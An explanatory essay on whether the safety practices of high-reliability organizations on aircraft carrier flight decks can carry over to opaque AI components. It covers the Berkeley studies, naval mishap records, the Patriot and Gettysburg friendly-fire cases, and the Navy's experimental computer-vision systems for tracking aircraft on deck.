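# Whether the safety practices of aircraft carrier flight decks can work with opaque AI components

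## How carrier flight decks keep accidents rare

A high-reliability organization runs hazardous, complex operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. The idea came from a small group of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who began asking in the mid-1980s why some organizations that could easily have had a disaster had not. They chose to study air traffic control, the power company Pacific Gas & Electric, and flight operations on the US Navy's aircraft carriers, and they considered the carriers the most extreme of the three.

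Their explanation of the carriers' record emphasized what crews do more than the equipment they have. Several people check the same thing, decisions go to whoever understands the problem best, training never stops, and crews treat small errors as warnings of large ones. These practices depend on somebody aboard being able to learn how each machine fails. That was a fair assumption for winches, radars and catapults, but it may not hold for an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose answers nobody on the ship can fully explain.

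### A launch and a recovery

A carrier launches and lands aircraft in cycles. After one group takes off, the deck crew clears the landing area for the group that went out earlier. Sailors guide each jet to a catapult, attach it, check it and get clear before the catapult accelerates it to flying speed. Nearby, other sailors fuel aircraft with their engines running and handle live bombs and rockets. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), a senior officer compares the deck to San Francisco airport shrunk to a single short runway that rocks from side to side, where planes take off and land at the same time and at half the normal interval. He adds that the staff are 20-year-olds, half of whom have never seen an aeroplane close up.

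Landing is harder than taking off. The pilot lowers a hook at the tail of the aircraft and has to catch one of the steel cables that lie across the deck. These cables run to engines below deck that absorb the aircraft's momentum, and the whole system is called the arresting gear. Heavier aircraft need more braking, so crews reset the gear for each arrival. Somebody identifies the incoming aircraft and its weight, then four teams in separate compartments set four engines by hand. People repeat the settings in two other places, primary flight control (the tower in the ship's superstructure) and the landing signal officer's platform at the edge of the flight deck.

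The landing signal officer is a pilot who judges each approach by eye, radios corrections and can order the aircraft to go round again. The pilot flying the aircraft also watches the Fresnel lens, a set of lights beside the landing area that looks different if the aircraft is too high or too low. At touchdown the pilot goes to full power in case the hook misses every cable and the aircraft has to fly off.

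The aircraft handling officer, usually called "the handler", is responsible for finding room for the aircraft once it has stopped. The handler works in a room called Flight Deck Control, where the handler's crew tracks every aircraft on deck by moving models around a tabletop plan that sailors call the Ouija board.

A mistake at any of these stations can lose an aircraft or stop the flying. If a team sets an arresting engine for too heavy an aircraft, the cable can pull the tailhook out. If the setting is too light, the aircraft can roll off the end of the deck into the sea. Rochlin and colleagues estimate that about one setting in a million has an uncorrected error with serious consequences. Bad parking causes trouble more slowly, as misplaced aircraft get in the way of launches and landings. In the worst case the deck is "locked" and nothing can move. One of the researchers tried the handler's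 job on the tabletop model and locked the deck so thoroughly that a real crew would have had to push an aircraft overboard to free it. The first crew of a new carrier could not arrange the deck properly because the builders had set the model at right angles to the real deck and blocked the handler's view from his only window.

### Why a good record was surprising

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, a view now known as normal accident theory. The book grew out of his study of the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island. He called such accidents "normal" because their possibility lies in the system's design, so punishing a careless operator does not remove it.

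Aircraft carriers have a lot of interactive complexity, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways operators do not expect or cannot see. Rochlin and colleagues concluded that no one, on the ship or off it, could know the content and order of every task needed to fly the aircraft safely. They had seen an attempt to record such knowledge in ZOG, a computer system on the carrier Carl Vinson. ZOG would have worked as its designers intended only if the crew had entered almost complete knowledge of the ship's operations, which in retrospect looked close to impossible.

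Tight coupling means that one event follows another so quickly or rigidly that there is little time to step in. An aircraft on final approach cannot wait while officers discuss the arresting gear setting. Events on deck happen too fast for anyone to refer a problem up the chain of command, which is one reason even the most junior sailor there may halt flight operations.

Perrow's argument implies that disasters should be expected in an organization like this. The Berkeley group opened its article by contrasting that expectation with a handful of organizations that seemed to do dangerous work every day without disasters. Perrow's followers and the high-reliability school still disagree about which side the evidence favours.

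### What the Berkeley team did

Gene Rochlin and Todd La Porte were political scientists, and Karlene Roberts was an organizational psychologist. Karl Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the project began with a one-day workshop aboard the Carl Vinson, which managers from air traffic control and the power company also attended. The managers came away thinking that all three organizations faced the same difficulties.

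The team then went to sea with two carriers, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, under four captains in all. It watched them through training and workup (the period at sea when a ship and its air wing prepare to deploy) from Alameda and San Diego, and then across the Pacific into the South China Sea. Roberts also observed the first sea trials of a third ship, the Theodore Roosevelt.

The researchers relied on observation and many conversations with sailors of all ranks. Roberts explains that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use because both assume that the researcher already knows roughly what is going on, and there was no earlier literature to draw on. The talk on the ship's communication circuits during landings at first sounded barely coherent to the researchers. With experience, they noticed that seasoned sailors were listening for something that did not fit more than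 they were following the words.

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts called their findings preliminary. They said their research was far from complete, especially in comparing carriers with other organizations, and acknowledged that they had limited exposure to a few aspects of operations. They also wrote for a Navy journal and thanked the Navy for hosting them.

The study's design has limits beyond those the team listed in 1987. The team chose organizations that had done well and had no accident-prone carriers for comparison, so a practice common to good and bad ships would have looked like a cause of success. Roberts concedes that most researchers in the field still choose cases this way. She adds that the team knew little about the ships' past, so it could not tell useful practices from leftover ones. The team also studied only flight operations, though a carrier's crew must also navigate, store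 weapons and feed some six thousand people. That omission matters because the Enterprise ran aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego, at around the time of the fieldwork. Rochlin and colleagues thought an overloaded exercise might have been partly to blame.

The Navy cut the workup of one of the carriers by two weeks to save money, so the crew had to finish its training during a demanding ocean exercise. The observers judged the risks to people and equipment visibly higher. This was the closest they came to a comparison, though an unplanned one, because it was the only time a practice was partly removed while they were watching. It involved a single ship, and they judged the risk by eye.

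### Four practices and five principles

What they saw can be sorted under four headings, though the article of 1987 does not use all of these names.

Redundancy means that if one person or machine fails, another can do the job or catch the mistake. On a carrier it includes duplicate equipment, spare parts and, most interesting to the researchers, decisions that several people check at once. Deference to expertise means that in a crisis or at high tempo, the person who knows most about the problem decides, whatever their rank. Training is continuous. Nearly everybody teaches one job while learning another, and new people keep arriving, so the ship struck the visitors as "one gigantic school". Preoccupation with failure means treating small anomalies as symptoms of something larger, so a near miss, an error that could have caused an accident but did not, deserves as much attention as a minor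 accident.

In 1999 Weick, with Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld, went back over the case studies that had piled up by then and drew five principles from them. These have since become the standard summary of the field:

- Preoccupation with failure, as above. A set of slides from the Finnish transport agency, Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, renders the attitude as an assumption that "each day will be a bad day", and concedes that it is hard to keep up.
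- Reluctance to simplify interpretations: people resist the first tidy explanation of what is happening and look for colleagues who see it differently.
- Sensitivity to operations: people keep a close watch on what the system is doing now, including whether its safeguards still work.
- Commitment to resilience: people expect errors to get through, and build up the ability to contain them and recover.
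- Deference to expertise. A later version, which Roberts quotes from Sutcliffe, speaks instead of flexible decision structures that move problems to "pockets of expertise".

Deference to expertise is on both the 1999 list of five principles and Roberts's list of early findings. Redundancy and continuous training are only on Roberts's list, but they help put the five principles into practice. Crews use backups and cross-checks to stay resilient and keep watch on operations, and training builds the expertise that others defer to.

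Nobody used the term "preoccupation with failure" in 1987, but the researchers had already observed it. The Navy's standard flying manuals, known as NATOPS, seemed to them "the book of historical errors", a collection of rules against things that had once ended badly. They also considered routine and lack of challenge major threats to reliability, because both breed complacency.

Reluctance to simplify and sensitivity to operations are more like attitudes that all four practices need than separate practices. A sailor who cross-checks a setting without paying attention to the aircraft that is actually arriving adds very little safety.

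By 2006, Navy squadrons could request a safety survey developed from studies of high-reliability organizations, according to *Aviation3750*, a magazine supplement from the Naval Safety Center (now the Naval Safety Command). Some 96 or 97 percent of the aircrew who answered agreed that their command emphasized safety, but only about 80 percent agreed that it enforced the safety rules it preached, such as those on rest. So the practices can vary within naval aviation, and a squadron can praise them more than it follows them.

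### The mishap record

The Navy calls its worst accidents Class A mishaps. These involve a death or permanent total disability, a destroyed aircraft, or at least $2.5 million in damage (*Flying*, 2021). The usual measure is the number of mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, which has fallen greatly over eighty years. The Naval Safety Command's *The History of the School of Aviation Safety* puts the rate at 83.3 in 1945, when naval aviation lost 6,497 aircraft outside combat and 3,171 pilots and aircrew died. Between 1980 and 2000, the years around the Berkeley fieldwork, the rate averaged 2.55, but there were still 822 mishaps and 665 deaths (Navy Times, *Navy safety boss grapples with 14 spike in aviation mishaps*, 2015).

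By 25 August 2026, with about five weeks of the fiscal year left, the Navy had had nine Class A flight mishaps with crewed aircraft, a rate of 1.36 (Naval Safety Command, 2026). Fiscal 2025 ended with eleven mishaps and a rate of 1.46, up from eight and 1.03 the year before (Naval Safety Command, 2025). Aviation Week covered the fiscal 2025 rate in *U.S. Navy’s Critical Flight Mishap Rate Highest In 11 Years* (2025). The ten-year average is 8.2 mishaps and a rate of 1.00.

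| Period | Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours | What the rate covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 83.3 | Naval aviation | Naval Safety Command |
| 1953 | 51.2 | Naval aviation | Naval Safety Command |
| 1956 | 33.48 | Naval aviation | Naval Safety Center |
| 1980–2000 | 2.55 | Navy | Navy Times |
| 1999–2003 | 1.89 | Naval aviation | Naval Safety Command |
| 2006, part-year | 1.83 | Naval aviation | Naval Safety Center |
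| Fiscal 2014 | 1.69 | Navy | Navy Times |
| Fiscal 2016–2025, average | 1.00 | Navy, crewed aircraft in flight | Naval Safety Command |
| Fiscal 2025 | 1.46 | Navy, crewed aircraft in flight | Naval Safety Command |
| Fiscal 2026, to 25 August | 1.36 | Navy, crewed aircraft in flight | Naval Safety Command |

The recent rise is weak evidence of anything, because a count that averages 8.2 a year will vary by about three either way through chance alone. Rising prices for aircraft parts also push more incidents over the damage threshold, the Navy's safety office told *Flying*. Four of the 2025 aviation mishaps across the Navy and Marine Corps appeared to be connected to combat in the Red Sea, according to the year-end count in Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight*. Comparisons with the 1950s are even less reliable, because the Navy used different damage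 classes then.

A larger problem is that these rates cover all Navy flying, from shore bases as well as ships, with no separate rate for carrier decks. In September 2014, two F/A-18 fighters from the Carl Vinson, the ship where the Berkeley project began, collided over the Pacific west of Wake Island. One pilot was lost, and the Navy wrote off $149.3 million of aircraft. The collision counts as a carrier mishap in the statistics, although neither the arresting gear nor the handler was involved.

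The practices also don't account for the whole decline in the accident rate. Most of it came before the researchers went aboard, and the average rate for 1980–2000 was less than a tenth of the 1956 rate. The Naval Safety Center mentions better aircraft but credits four changes with the decline: the angled deck, which lets an aircraft that misses the cables fly off again without hitting the ones parked ahead; the Fresnel lens; arresting gear at airfields ashore; and NATOPS, which gave every squadron the same written procedures. The Christian Science Monitor's *How US Navy tries to stem air crash rate* adds the steam catapult, which it reports is generally agreed to have helped. Flying also became safer in services that have no carriers. The rate for all US military aviation fell from about 4.3 in 1975 to 1.5 in 1995, according to *Military Aircraft Safety* (1996), a report by GAO, the auditing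 office of the US Congress.

By the Navy's own account, human error played a part in about 80 percent of mishaps in both 1956 and 2006, while the total rate fell eighteenfold. The rate of mishaps involving human error must therefore have fallen about eighteenfold too. Some of that drop came from hardware that makes mistakes less likely to cause a mishap, such as the angled deck. Some of it may well have come from crews making fewer mistakes or catching more of them. NATOPS counts toward both explanations, since it is both a set of standard procedures and a record of past failures. Nobody can tell from these figures how much each contributed. Roberts notes that all three organizations took many years to reach the level her team saw, and the team did not study those years.

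Aircraft carriers do very dangerous work with few serious accidents. Engineering seems to explain a large part of this record, and the crews' safety practices are a plausible explanation for some of the rest. The evidence that the practices help comes from close observation of a few ships, and no one has tested their effect in a controlled study.

### What a crew knows about its machines

Carriers in the 1980s were full of electronics, but crews still did much of the critical work in ways they could see. Rochlin and colleagues noticed that operators read sophisticated radars and then logged the data in grease pencil, and that sailors set and checked the indicators for the arresting cables mechanically, by hand. Crews wanted new technology where it clearly improved both reliability and effectiveness. Otherwise they kept to proven methods until some unit had demonstrated and documented a better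 one in the field. This rule is sensible as long as a demonstration on one ship is good evidence of how the same machine will behave on another ship months later.

Developers train a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it), for many tasks without specifying it for any one of them. An arresting engine has a specification that gives the setting for each aircraft type and weight. No such table exists for a model that can summarize a maintenance log, suggest a parking plan and answer a question about the weather, so it is much less clear what would count as having tested it.

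A component is opaque to a ship when nobody aboard can say why it produced an output or when it will be wrong. Few sailors could explain how a radar works, but it isn't opaque to the ship, because technicians aboard can open it up, trace a fault and tell the watch which readings to distrust.

A technician's knowledge consists largely of failure modes, the particular ways a component goes wrong. For an arresting engine, the crew knows the two that matter, a setting that is too heavy and one that is too light, and what each does to the aircraft. The four practices all use this kind of knowledge, but in different ways. A second check helps only if the two checks don't tend to fail together. Deferring to an expert is possible only if someone understands the component. Training is useful only if last year's lessons still apply to this year's machine, and a crew that worries about failure must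 be able to recognize small failures when they happen.

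## What earlier automation did to carrier and air-defence crews

Since the Second World War, carrier crews have repeatedly had to learn how new machines fail, and they came to know some of those machines very well. Air-defence crews, who may have only seconds to decide whether an aircraft is hostile, have misjudged their machines with deadly results. This difference helps explain which machines people can learn to work with safely. Recent accidents in one carrier's strike group, none of them caused by a general-purpose AI model, also show how well the crews' practices were working before the introduction of such models.

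### New machines learned at sea

In 1946 the Navy's carrier crews were well practised with propeller aircraft that flew at about half the speed of sound and landed on a straight deck. When the Navy introduced the angled deck, crews had to relearn how to launch, land and park aircraft. Jets then required new procedures for these tasks and for maintenance, fuelling and engine storage. The Fresnel lens and air traffic control radar gave the ship much closer control over each approach.

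No book explained how to fit the new equipment into the old routines, and crews could practise only at sea. Rochlin and colleagues note that sailors wrote down little of what they worked out, so the only reliable way to learn it was on a working ship. The knowledge lasted because experienced people took it from ship to ship. Almost the whole crew of a carrier changes every forty months or so, but chief petty officers with long service in one specialty move between similar ships, and many officers have already served on another carrier.

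This way of learning was slow and probably led to deaths. Serious mishaps were still very common in 1953, while the fleet was changing over to jets, although nobody can say how many came from unfamiliar equipment. In 1987 the Soviet Navy was fitting out a large carrier but had no tradition of operating one. Rochlin and colleagues expected it to need several workups of perhaps two or three years each to match Western carriers, with deaths along the way unless the Soviets were remarkably lucky. Their estimate concerned catapults, cables and jets, which other navies had understood for decades.

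More recently, flight-control software called Precision Landing Mode changed what pilots do in the last seconds of a landing. Navy engineers first called it Magic Carpet, and it runs on the Super Hornet fighter and the Growler, its electronic-warfare version. In the traditional technique, the pilot controls the descent mainly with the throttle, and uses the stick to hold the nose at the right angle and stay lined up with the deck. These corrections interfere with one another, and the engines take a moment to respond. With the software, the pilot steers the aircraft's path up or down directly with the stick. The flight computer moves the flaps and other surfaces to change the wings' lift almost at once, and the throttle adjusts automatically. If the pilot lets go of the stick, the aircraft returns to the planned descent.

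Navy engineers and test pilots reported that pilots made far fewer corrections with the new mode and touched down closer to the intended spot. These were the developers' own results, but squadrons could soon check them on every landing. The pilot feels how well the system worked, the landing signal officer grades the approach, and everyone on deck can see which cable the hook caught.

Student pilots heading for Navy fighters used to land a training jet on a carrier before they earned their wings. In 2025 the Navy confirmed that it had dropped this requirement, citing Precision Landing Mode and better simulators. New pilots now make their first carrier landings later, in the squadrons that teach them to fly fleet aircraft. The change saves training time, but it may leave pilots with less practice in the older landing technique, which they would need if the software failed.

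*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, discusses the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice on parts of the aircraft made its speed readings inconsistent, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and it crashed into the Atlantic. Some analysts concluded that cockpits which protected pilots from their own mistakes had also weakened their flying skills. It is too early to know whether Navy pilots will lose skills in the same way.

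### Putting the ship's knowledge into a computer

ZOG, the computer system aboard the Carl Vinson, required far more from the crew than any landing aid did. It came from Carnegie Mellon University and was a network of linked screens, an early relative of the web, that sailors could browse for information such as regulations and maintenance instructions. Nobody aboard held all the knowledge it needed, so Rochlin and colleagues thought that just collecting and organizing the data would have taken a considerable special effort.

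A crew can learn the Fresnel lens without understanding the rest of the ship, because the lens does a single job. ZOG was not limited to one job, but its gaps would at least have been easy to notice, since a sailor who looked up a procedure that nobody had entered would have found nothing.

The Ouija board has been harder to replace than the Navy expected. In about 2011 the Navy planned to put a computerized version on every carrier by 2015. *Ouija Board Succombs to Technology*, a news item on Military.com, describes screens that would receive data directly from the flight deck. Only the Dwight D. Eisenhower had the system then, and the Navy was about to evaluate it. One handler objected that he was "not a fan of fixing things that are not broke".

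Handlers were still using the tabletop two years after the deadline. *Old School Meets New School* (Duffie, 2017), an article for the Office of Naval Research, describes it as a waist-high replica of the deck, six feet long, whose design had barely changed since the Second World War. Coloured thumbtacks on the model aircraft show which planes need maintenance or fuel and which are ready to fly. The board's one real drawback is that, to plan for bad weather, the crew has to rearrange the models and then put them all back.

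In 2016 the command in charge of the Navy's air forces asked for a portable digital version. The result was DSIMS, a touchscreen program that runs on an ordinary laptop. A handler can drag aircraft around a picture of the deck and save the arrangement for later planning or training. In 2017 its developers were about to test a prototype on several ships and hoped to issue the program to the whole fleet in 2018.

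Some of this slowness probably reflects the crews' preference for proven methods. The old board is also easy to check. If a model aircraft is in the wrong place, somebody can find out by looking out of the window or calling the deck. DSIMS keeps most of this simplicity, because it displays what people enter and leaves the parking decisions to the handler.

### Patriot and Aegis

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems that combine radar, computers and guided missiles. Both can find, identify and fire at a target without human input. To tell friends from enemies, they rely partly on Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radio query that a friendly aircraft answers automatically. Kahn and colleagues compare the two because the systems are very similar but the Army and Navy run them very differently. Both have about the same four levels of automation.

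| What the machine does | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Shows radar contacts, and a person identifies each one | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Labels contacts as friendly, unknown or hostile | Separate rules for IFF queries, identification and removing clutter, which the crew can switch on singly or together | Automatic identification mode |
| Picks out threats, and a person decides whether to fire | "Auto SM" doctrine | Semiautomatic engagement mode |
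| Fires at anything that meets set criteria unless a person stops it | "Auto-Special" doctrine | Automatic engagement mode |

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 flying from the carrier Kitty Hawk, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a friendly aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance in 2005 and found a chain of human and machine failures. It criticized Patriot's displays and software, and the Army's philosophy and procedures for operating it.

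Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, because a ballistic missile leaves a crew very little time to decide. The system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, which later analysts disputed, gave crews another reason to trust it. Critics also said training relied on rote drills and gave crews little practice in using judgement. Together, these influences taught operators to react quickly and trust the system.

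In some of the accidents, the system was semiautomatic, and a person approved firing at a target that the machine had wrongly identified. The operator was supposed to check the machine but had learned to agree with it. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence. Kahn and colleagues quote one researcher's conclusion that a semiautomatic system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automatic one.

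The Navy gives people a larger part in identifying contacts. Several qualified sailors work on each one, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. The Navy reformed its Aegis training after the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and in a 1991 manual it warned crews that the IFF equipment may well be faulty. It told them to have as many aircraft as possible look at a contact that does not answer, but to assume the contact is an enemy if time is short.

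Kahn and colleagues reasonably treat the manual as evidence that the Navy teaches its crews to distrust the machine. But the last instruction leaves a gap, because a hostile missile and a friendly jet with a lost IFF signal both look like a contact that does not answer, and a crew in a hurry has to treat them the same way.

The comparison relies on manuals, official guidance and a small number of accidents. Nobody has published a count of how often Army and Navy crews caught their systems' errors, so the comparison can't show that the Navy's approach is safer overall. The services also face different threats, and a Patriot crew defending against ballistic missiles may have good reason to automate more.

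### The Gettysburg shootdown

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F Super Hornet returning to the Harry S. Truman, the carrier the cruiser was protecting. The carrier and its escorts were in the Red Sea, under attack from drones and missiles launched by Yemen's Houthi movement. The two aviators ejected just before the missile hit, and both survived. Gettysburg fired a second missile at another Super Hornet and narrowly missed. The Navy released its investigation a year later, with large parts blacked out.

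Gettysburg's equipment had been unreliable for weeks. Investigators said its IFF system failed intermittently in several ways, sometimes displaying stale information, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Link 16, the network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also got worse. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that it went down for about three hours that evening. Around the time of the shootdown, the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead had a fault, and Gettysburg had reduced its own radar coverage so that a helicopter could land.

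While the jets were returning, a new shift took over in the cruiser's combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. When the jets appeared on their screens as "unknown", the operators mistook them for cruise missiles, although investigators found "multiple data points" showing that the aircraft were friendly.

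People could learn how the IFF failed, and several sailors told investigators that it failed often. The crew's problem was that the warnings never went properly up the chain of command and did not reach the people who needed them that night.

The crew had also had little practice with the rest of the group. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) explains that the Navy cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days because it was short of refuelling ships. The exercise lost a larger share of its time than the shortened workup that had worried Rochlin and colleagues. Gettysburg spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the group. The cruiser was in charge of the group's air defence but did not help plan that night's air strikes, and members of its watch team did not understand when the jets would launch or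 return. One strike group official told investigators that there had never been time to find out what did not work and try something else.

Several people could have caught the mistake, but no one stopped it in time. The first sign on the strike group's staff came when its lawyer noticed friendly markings on a contact that others had identified as a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The group's battle watch captain still gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard.

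In 1987 Rochlin and colleagues counted people who were "just watching" in a carrier's combat centre as a form of redundancy, and noted that other ships in the group could back up the carrier's tasks. The Gettysburg and the Truman had this kind of redundancy, but a watcher helps only if they have better information than the person who is wrong and speak up. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs or not voicing concerns, and for trusting the ship's technology too much.

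The IFF problem also went well beyond one ship. A Navy officer told reporters that the Navy had found it "across the board" and was fixing the software, and that crews had encountered other faults in the Aegis code during combat. The Navy has spent more than $55 million on corrections. A fault like this can lead to a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several checks that were meant to be independent. If two ships run the same faulty software, the second is a weaker check on the first than it appears to be.

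Accounts differ on how much the equipment mattered. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, but also lists the IFF and radar malfunctions among the reasons the jets appeared as unknown. In the passage TWZ quotes, investigators counted the ship's "deficient" IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances. They still blamed the commanding officer, because he could have understood the problems and worked around them. That judgement makes sense for a system like IFF, whose faults sailors had already seen, but it would be harder to blame a captain for not anticipating the errors of a component that nobody aboard understood.

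### The Truman's other accidents

The strike group had three more accidents in the next five months. In February 2025 the Truman hit a merchant ship near the Suez Canal. The carrier was travelling through crowded water at 19 knots, although the canal authority recommends 7 or 8. At that speed it would have needed almost a mile and a half to stop after halting its engines, according to Associated Press' *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* (2025). Investigators blamed the bridge team's decisions, poor training and poor communication. They also compared the collision to two in 2017 that killed 17 sailors, after which the Navy had promised to deal with overwork and inadequate training.

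In April the Truman turned sharply to avoid a ballistic missile while sailors were moving an F/A-18 in the hangar. They had just removed the chocks and chains that held it, and the officers on the bridge had not warned them of the turn. The jet slid overboard and took its tow tractor with it. The deck was more slippery than usual, partly because constant flying had left no time for the regular ten-day scrubs.

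U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives brake failure as the primary cause of the loss of a jet. Investigators could not find out why the brakes did not hold because the jet was underwater. They recommended that the sailor at the brakes lose his or her qualification because of gaps in that sailor's knowledge of the system. The Navy can't be sure whether the failure was mainly one of equipment or training.

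The last accident involved the arresting gear. In May an F/A-18F caught a cable, which gave way after slowing the jet too much for it to take off again. The jet went into the sea, and both aviators ejected. Investigators traced the failure to a missing washer in a shock absorber below deck. Without the washer, a large connecting pin moved slowly out of place over at least 50 landings until it sheared off. Sailors missed the problem during maintenance the day before and in checks on the day itself. Breaking Defense reports that several warning signs should have been visible in routine inspections.

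This is surprising because arresting gear had one of the best safety records that Rochlin and colleagues found. The Enterprise reached its 250,000th arrested landing while they were aboard in 1987. By then its crews had made about a million separate engine settings, with no recorded case of a wrong setting causing the loss of an aircraft. As many as a dozen people could be listening while teams set the engines, so someone was likely to notice a wrong number.

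Those listeners would not have noticed a pin working loose below deck. The cross-checks protected against a wrong setting, which was the failure crews had in mind. Routine inspection had to find a missing washer, and in 2025 the team responsible for it was short of people and training. Investigators described the arresting gear team's "low level of knowledge", and a senior Navy official told reporters that 18,000 posts at sea were unfilled. Rear Admiral Sean Bailey, who commanded the strike group at the time, wrote that people "at all levels of leadership were complicit" in letting the maintenance decline.

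Losing three aircraft like this is unusual. "The norm is 0 to 1," a former officer named Lippold told Task & Purpose. But the investigations cover one deployment, much of it under attack, so they aren't evidence that every carrier has the same problems. Investigators who already know how things ended can also spot neglected warnings more easily than a tired crew could at the time. Still, the investigations show that a ship can lose these practices while keeping the same ranks, manuals and checklists, even with machines that a trained sailor could understand. An AI model would add to the checks the crew had to do when they were already struggling to check the ship's cables.

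### What the absorbed machines had in common

The machines that crews learned to use well had a narrow function, behaved consistently and failed visibly. The Fresnel lens and the arresting gear, for example, each do one job, so they could fail in only a limited number of ways, and crews could learn most of them.

Automation with a narrow function can still be unsafe if its users don't know about it. MCAS, the software that Boeing added to its 737 Max airliner, was meant only to keep the aircraft stable and away from a stall. Boeing did not explain the change well to pilots, who did not react to MCAS failures as the company had assumed. Two crashes killed 346 people. Kahn and colleagues regard this partly as a departure from Boeing's own principle of designing around what pilots already know.

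Crews can apply lessons from one ship to another when equipment behaves consistently. A chief who learned to recognize a worn cable on one carrier can teach that skill on the next, because cables wear in much the same way on both. Lessons about software carry over less well, since an update can change how a system behaves on many ships at once. Precision Landing Mode is also software, but pilots can quickly notice a change in it because each landing gives them a clear result.

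A failure is visible if someone who looks can tell that something is wrong. The Truman's loose pin was visible, though nobody recognized it in time. A wrong label on a Patriot display looked exactly like a correct one. On Gettysburg's screens, a friendly jet whose IFF signal had been lost looked like a missile that had never sent one. To tell the two apart, the crew would have had to compare the screen with something else, such as the plan for the jets' return, which many people on watch did not know.

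## AI on carriers and their escorts today

Most of the AI that the Navy is developing for flight decks does one job, like the Fresnel lens or the arresting gear. These narrow perception models turn camera images into a single kind of answer, such as where an aircraft is parked or what its side number is. Nobody can fully explain why a model gave a particular answer, but a sailor with a clear view of the deck can see whether it is right. General-purpose models are already widely used elsewhere in the US military, and the Navy plans to start putting generative AI on ships by the end of 2026.

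| System | Stage | What it takes in | What it gives out | Human task it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATRIOT | Research prototype | Video from cameras on the carrier | Position and heading of each aircraft | Tracking aircraft by eye |
| NOCTRNAL | Research prototype | Ordinary and thermal images | Aircraft side numbers | Reading numbers and reporting them to the handler |
| PETA | Research prototype | Video of a helicopter landing on a ship | The helicopter's position relative to the landing area | Judging by eye whether it is inside the area |
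| AI in Maritime Operations Centers | In use | Large sets of military data | Summaries and possible courses of action | Staff analysis and planning |
| Seahawk uncrewed vessel | Deployed | Operators' orders | Movement of a ship with nobody aboard | Crewing a vessel |
| Vessel detection on five destroyers | Planned | Sensor data | Other vessels nearby | Keeping a lookout |
| Language models and agents on warships | Planned | Text and data held aboard | Text, summaries and recommendations | Depends on the apps that sailors build |

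### Tracking aircraft with cameras

The handler's crew relies on sailors who find each aircraft by eye. *Computer Vision for Carriers* (Goodman, Hing and colleagues, 2023) describes how several of them watch the deck throughout flight operations and enter what they see on a digital ouija board. The board is part of a larger data system that also displays fuel, weapons and the state of the launch and recovery equipment, according to *Aviation Data Management and Control System* by NAVAIR, the command that develops the Navy's aircraft and their equipment. The system displays what people have entered and is not AI.

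Goodman and colleagues, engineers at a Navy research centre in Lakehurst, New Jersey, argue that manual tracking is tiring and causes delays and errors. They don't report how often sailors record an aircraft in the wrong place, so there is no human error rate to compare with a machine's. The team used cameras because Navy requirements rule out fitting location sensors such as GPS.

The prototype, PATRIOT, takes video from cameras on the carrier's island and fills in the board automatically. (The name stands for Panoramic Asset Tracking of Real-Time Information for the Ouija Tabletop and is unrelated to the Army's Patriot missile.) In its most accurate versions, a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples, first finds 17 key points on an aircraft in the picture. PATRIOT then uses a three-dimensional model of the aircraft and measurements of each camera's position and optics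 to calculate where the aircraft is. It searches for the position and heading that would make the model's 17 points appear as close as possible to the ones the network found.

Only the first step involves learning from examples. The second is ordinary geometry, so its faults should be easier to understand. If somebody knocked a camera out of alignment, every aircraft in its view would probably shift on the board in a similar way, and a crew could learn to recognize the pattern.

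The engineers compared four versions. OpenPifPaf and HHRNet detect key points across the whole picture and then group them into aircraft. HRNet first uses a separate detector to draw a box around each aircraft, then detects the key points inside it. The encoder-decoder doesn't use key points. It estimates the heading directly from the picture and uses the centre of the box as the aircraft's position.

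To train them, the team labelled 4,964 images from cameras aboard the Harry S. Truman and set aside another 553 for validation and testing. It also generated 10,000 artificial images using free 3D models of a carrier and an F/A-18. The error figures come from a separate artificial video in which two aircraft moved and sometimes disappeared partly or completely from view. To meet the specification, an estimate had to be within one metre and half a degree.

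| Version | Estimates within specification (aircraft 1, 2) | Median position error (aircraft 1, 2) | Median heading error (aircraft 1, 2) | Median processing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPifPaf | 94%, 95% | 0.4 m, 0.4 m | 0.3°, 0.3° | 69 ms |
| HHRNet | 87%, 94% | 0.4 m, 0.6 m | 0.3°, 0.5° | 729 ms |
| HRNet with detector | 90%, 83% | 0.9 m, 1.1 m | 0.7°, 0.7° | 170 ms |
| Encoder-decoder with detector | 12%, 18% | 3.2 m, 4.8 m | 11°, 3.7° | 2,279 ms |

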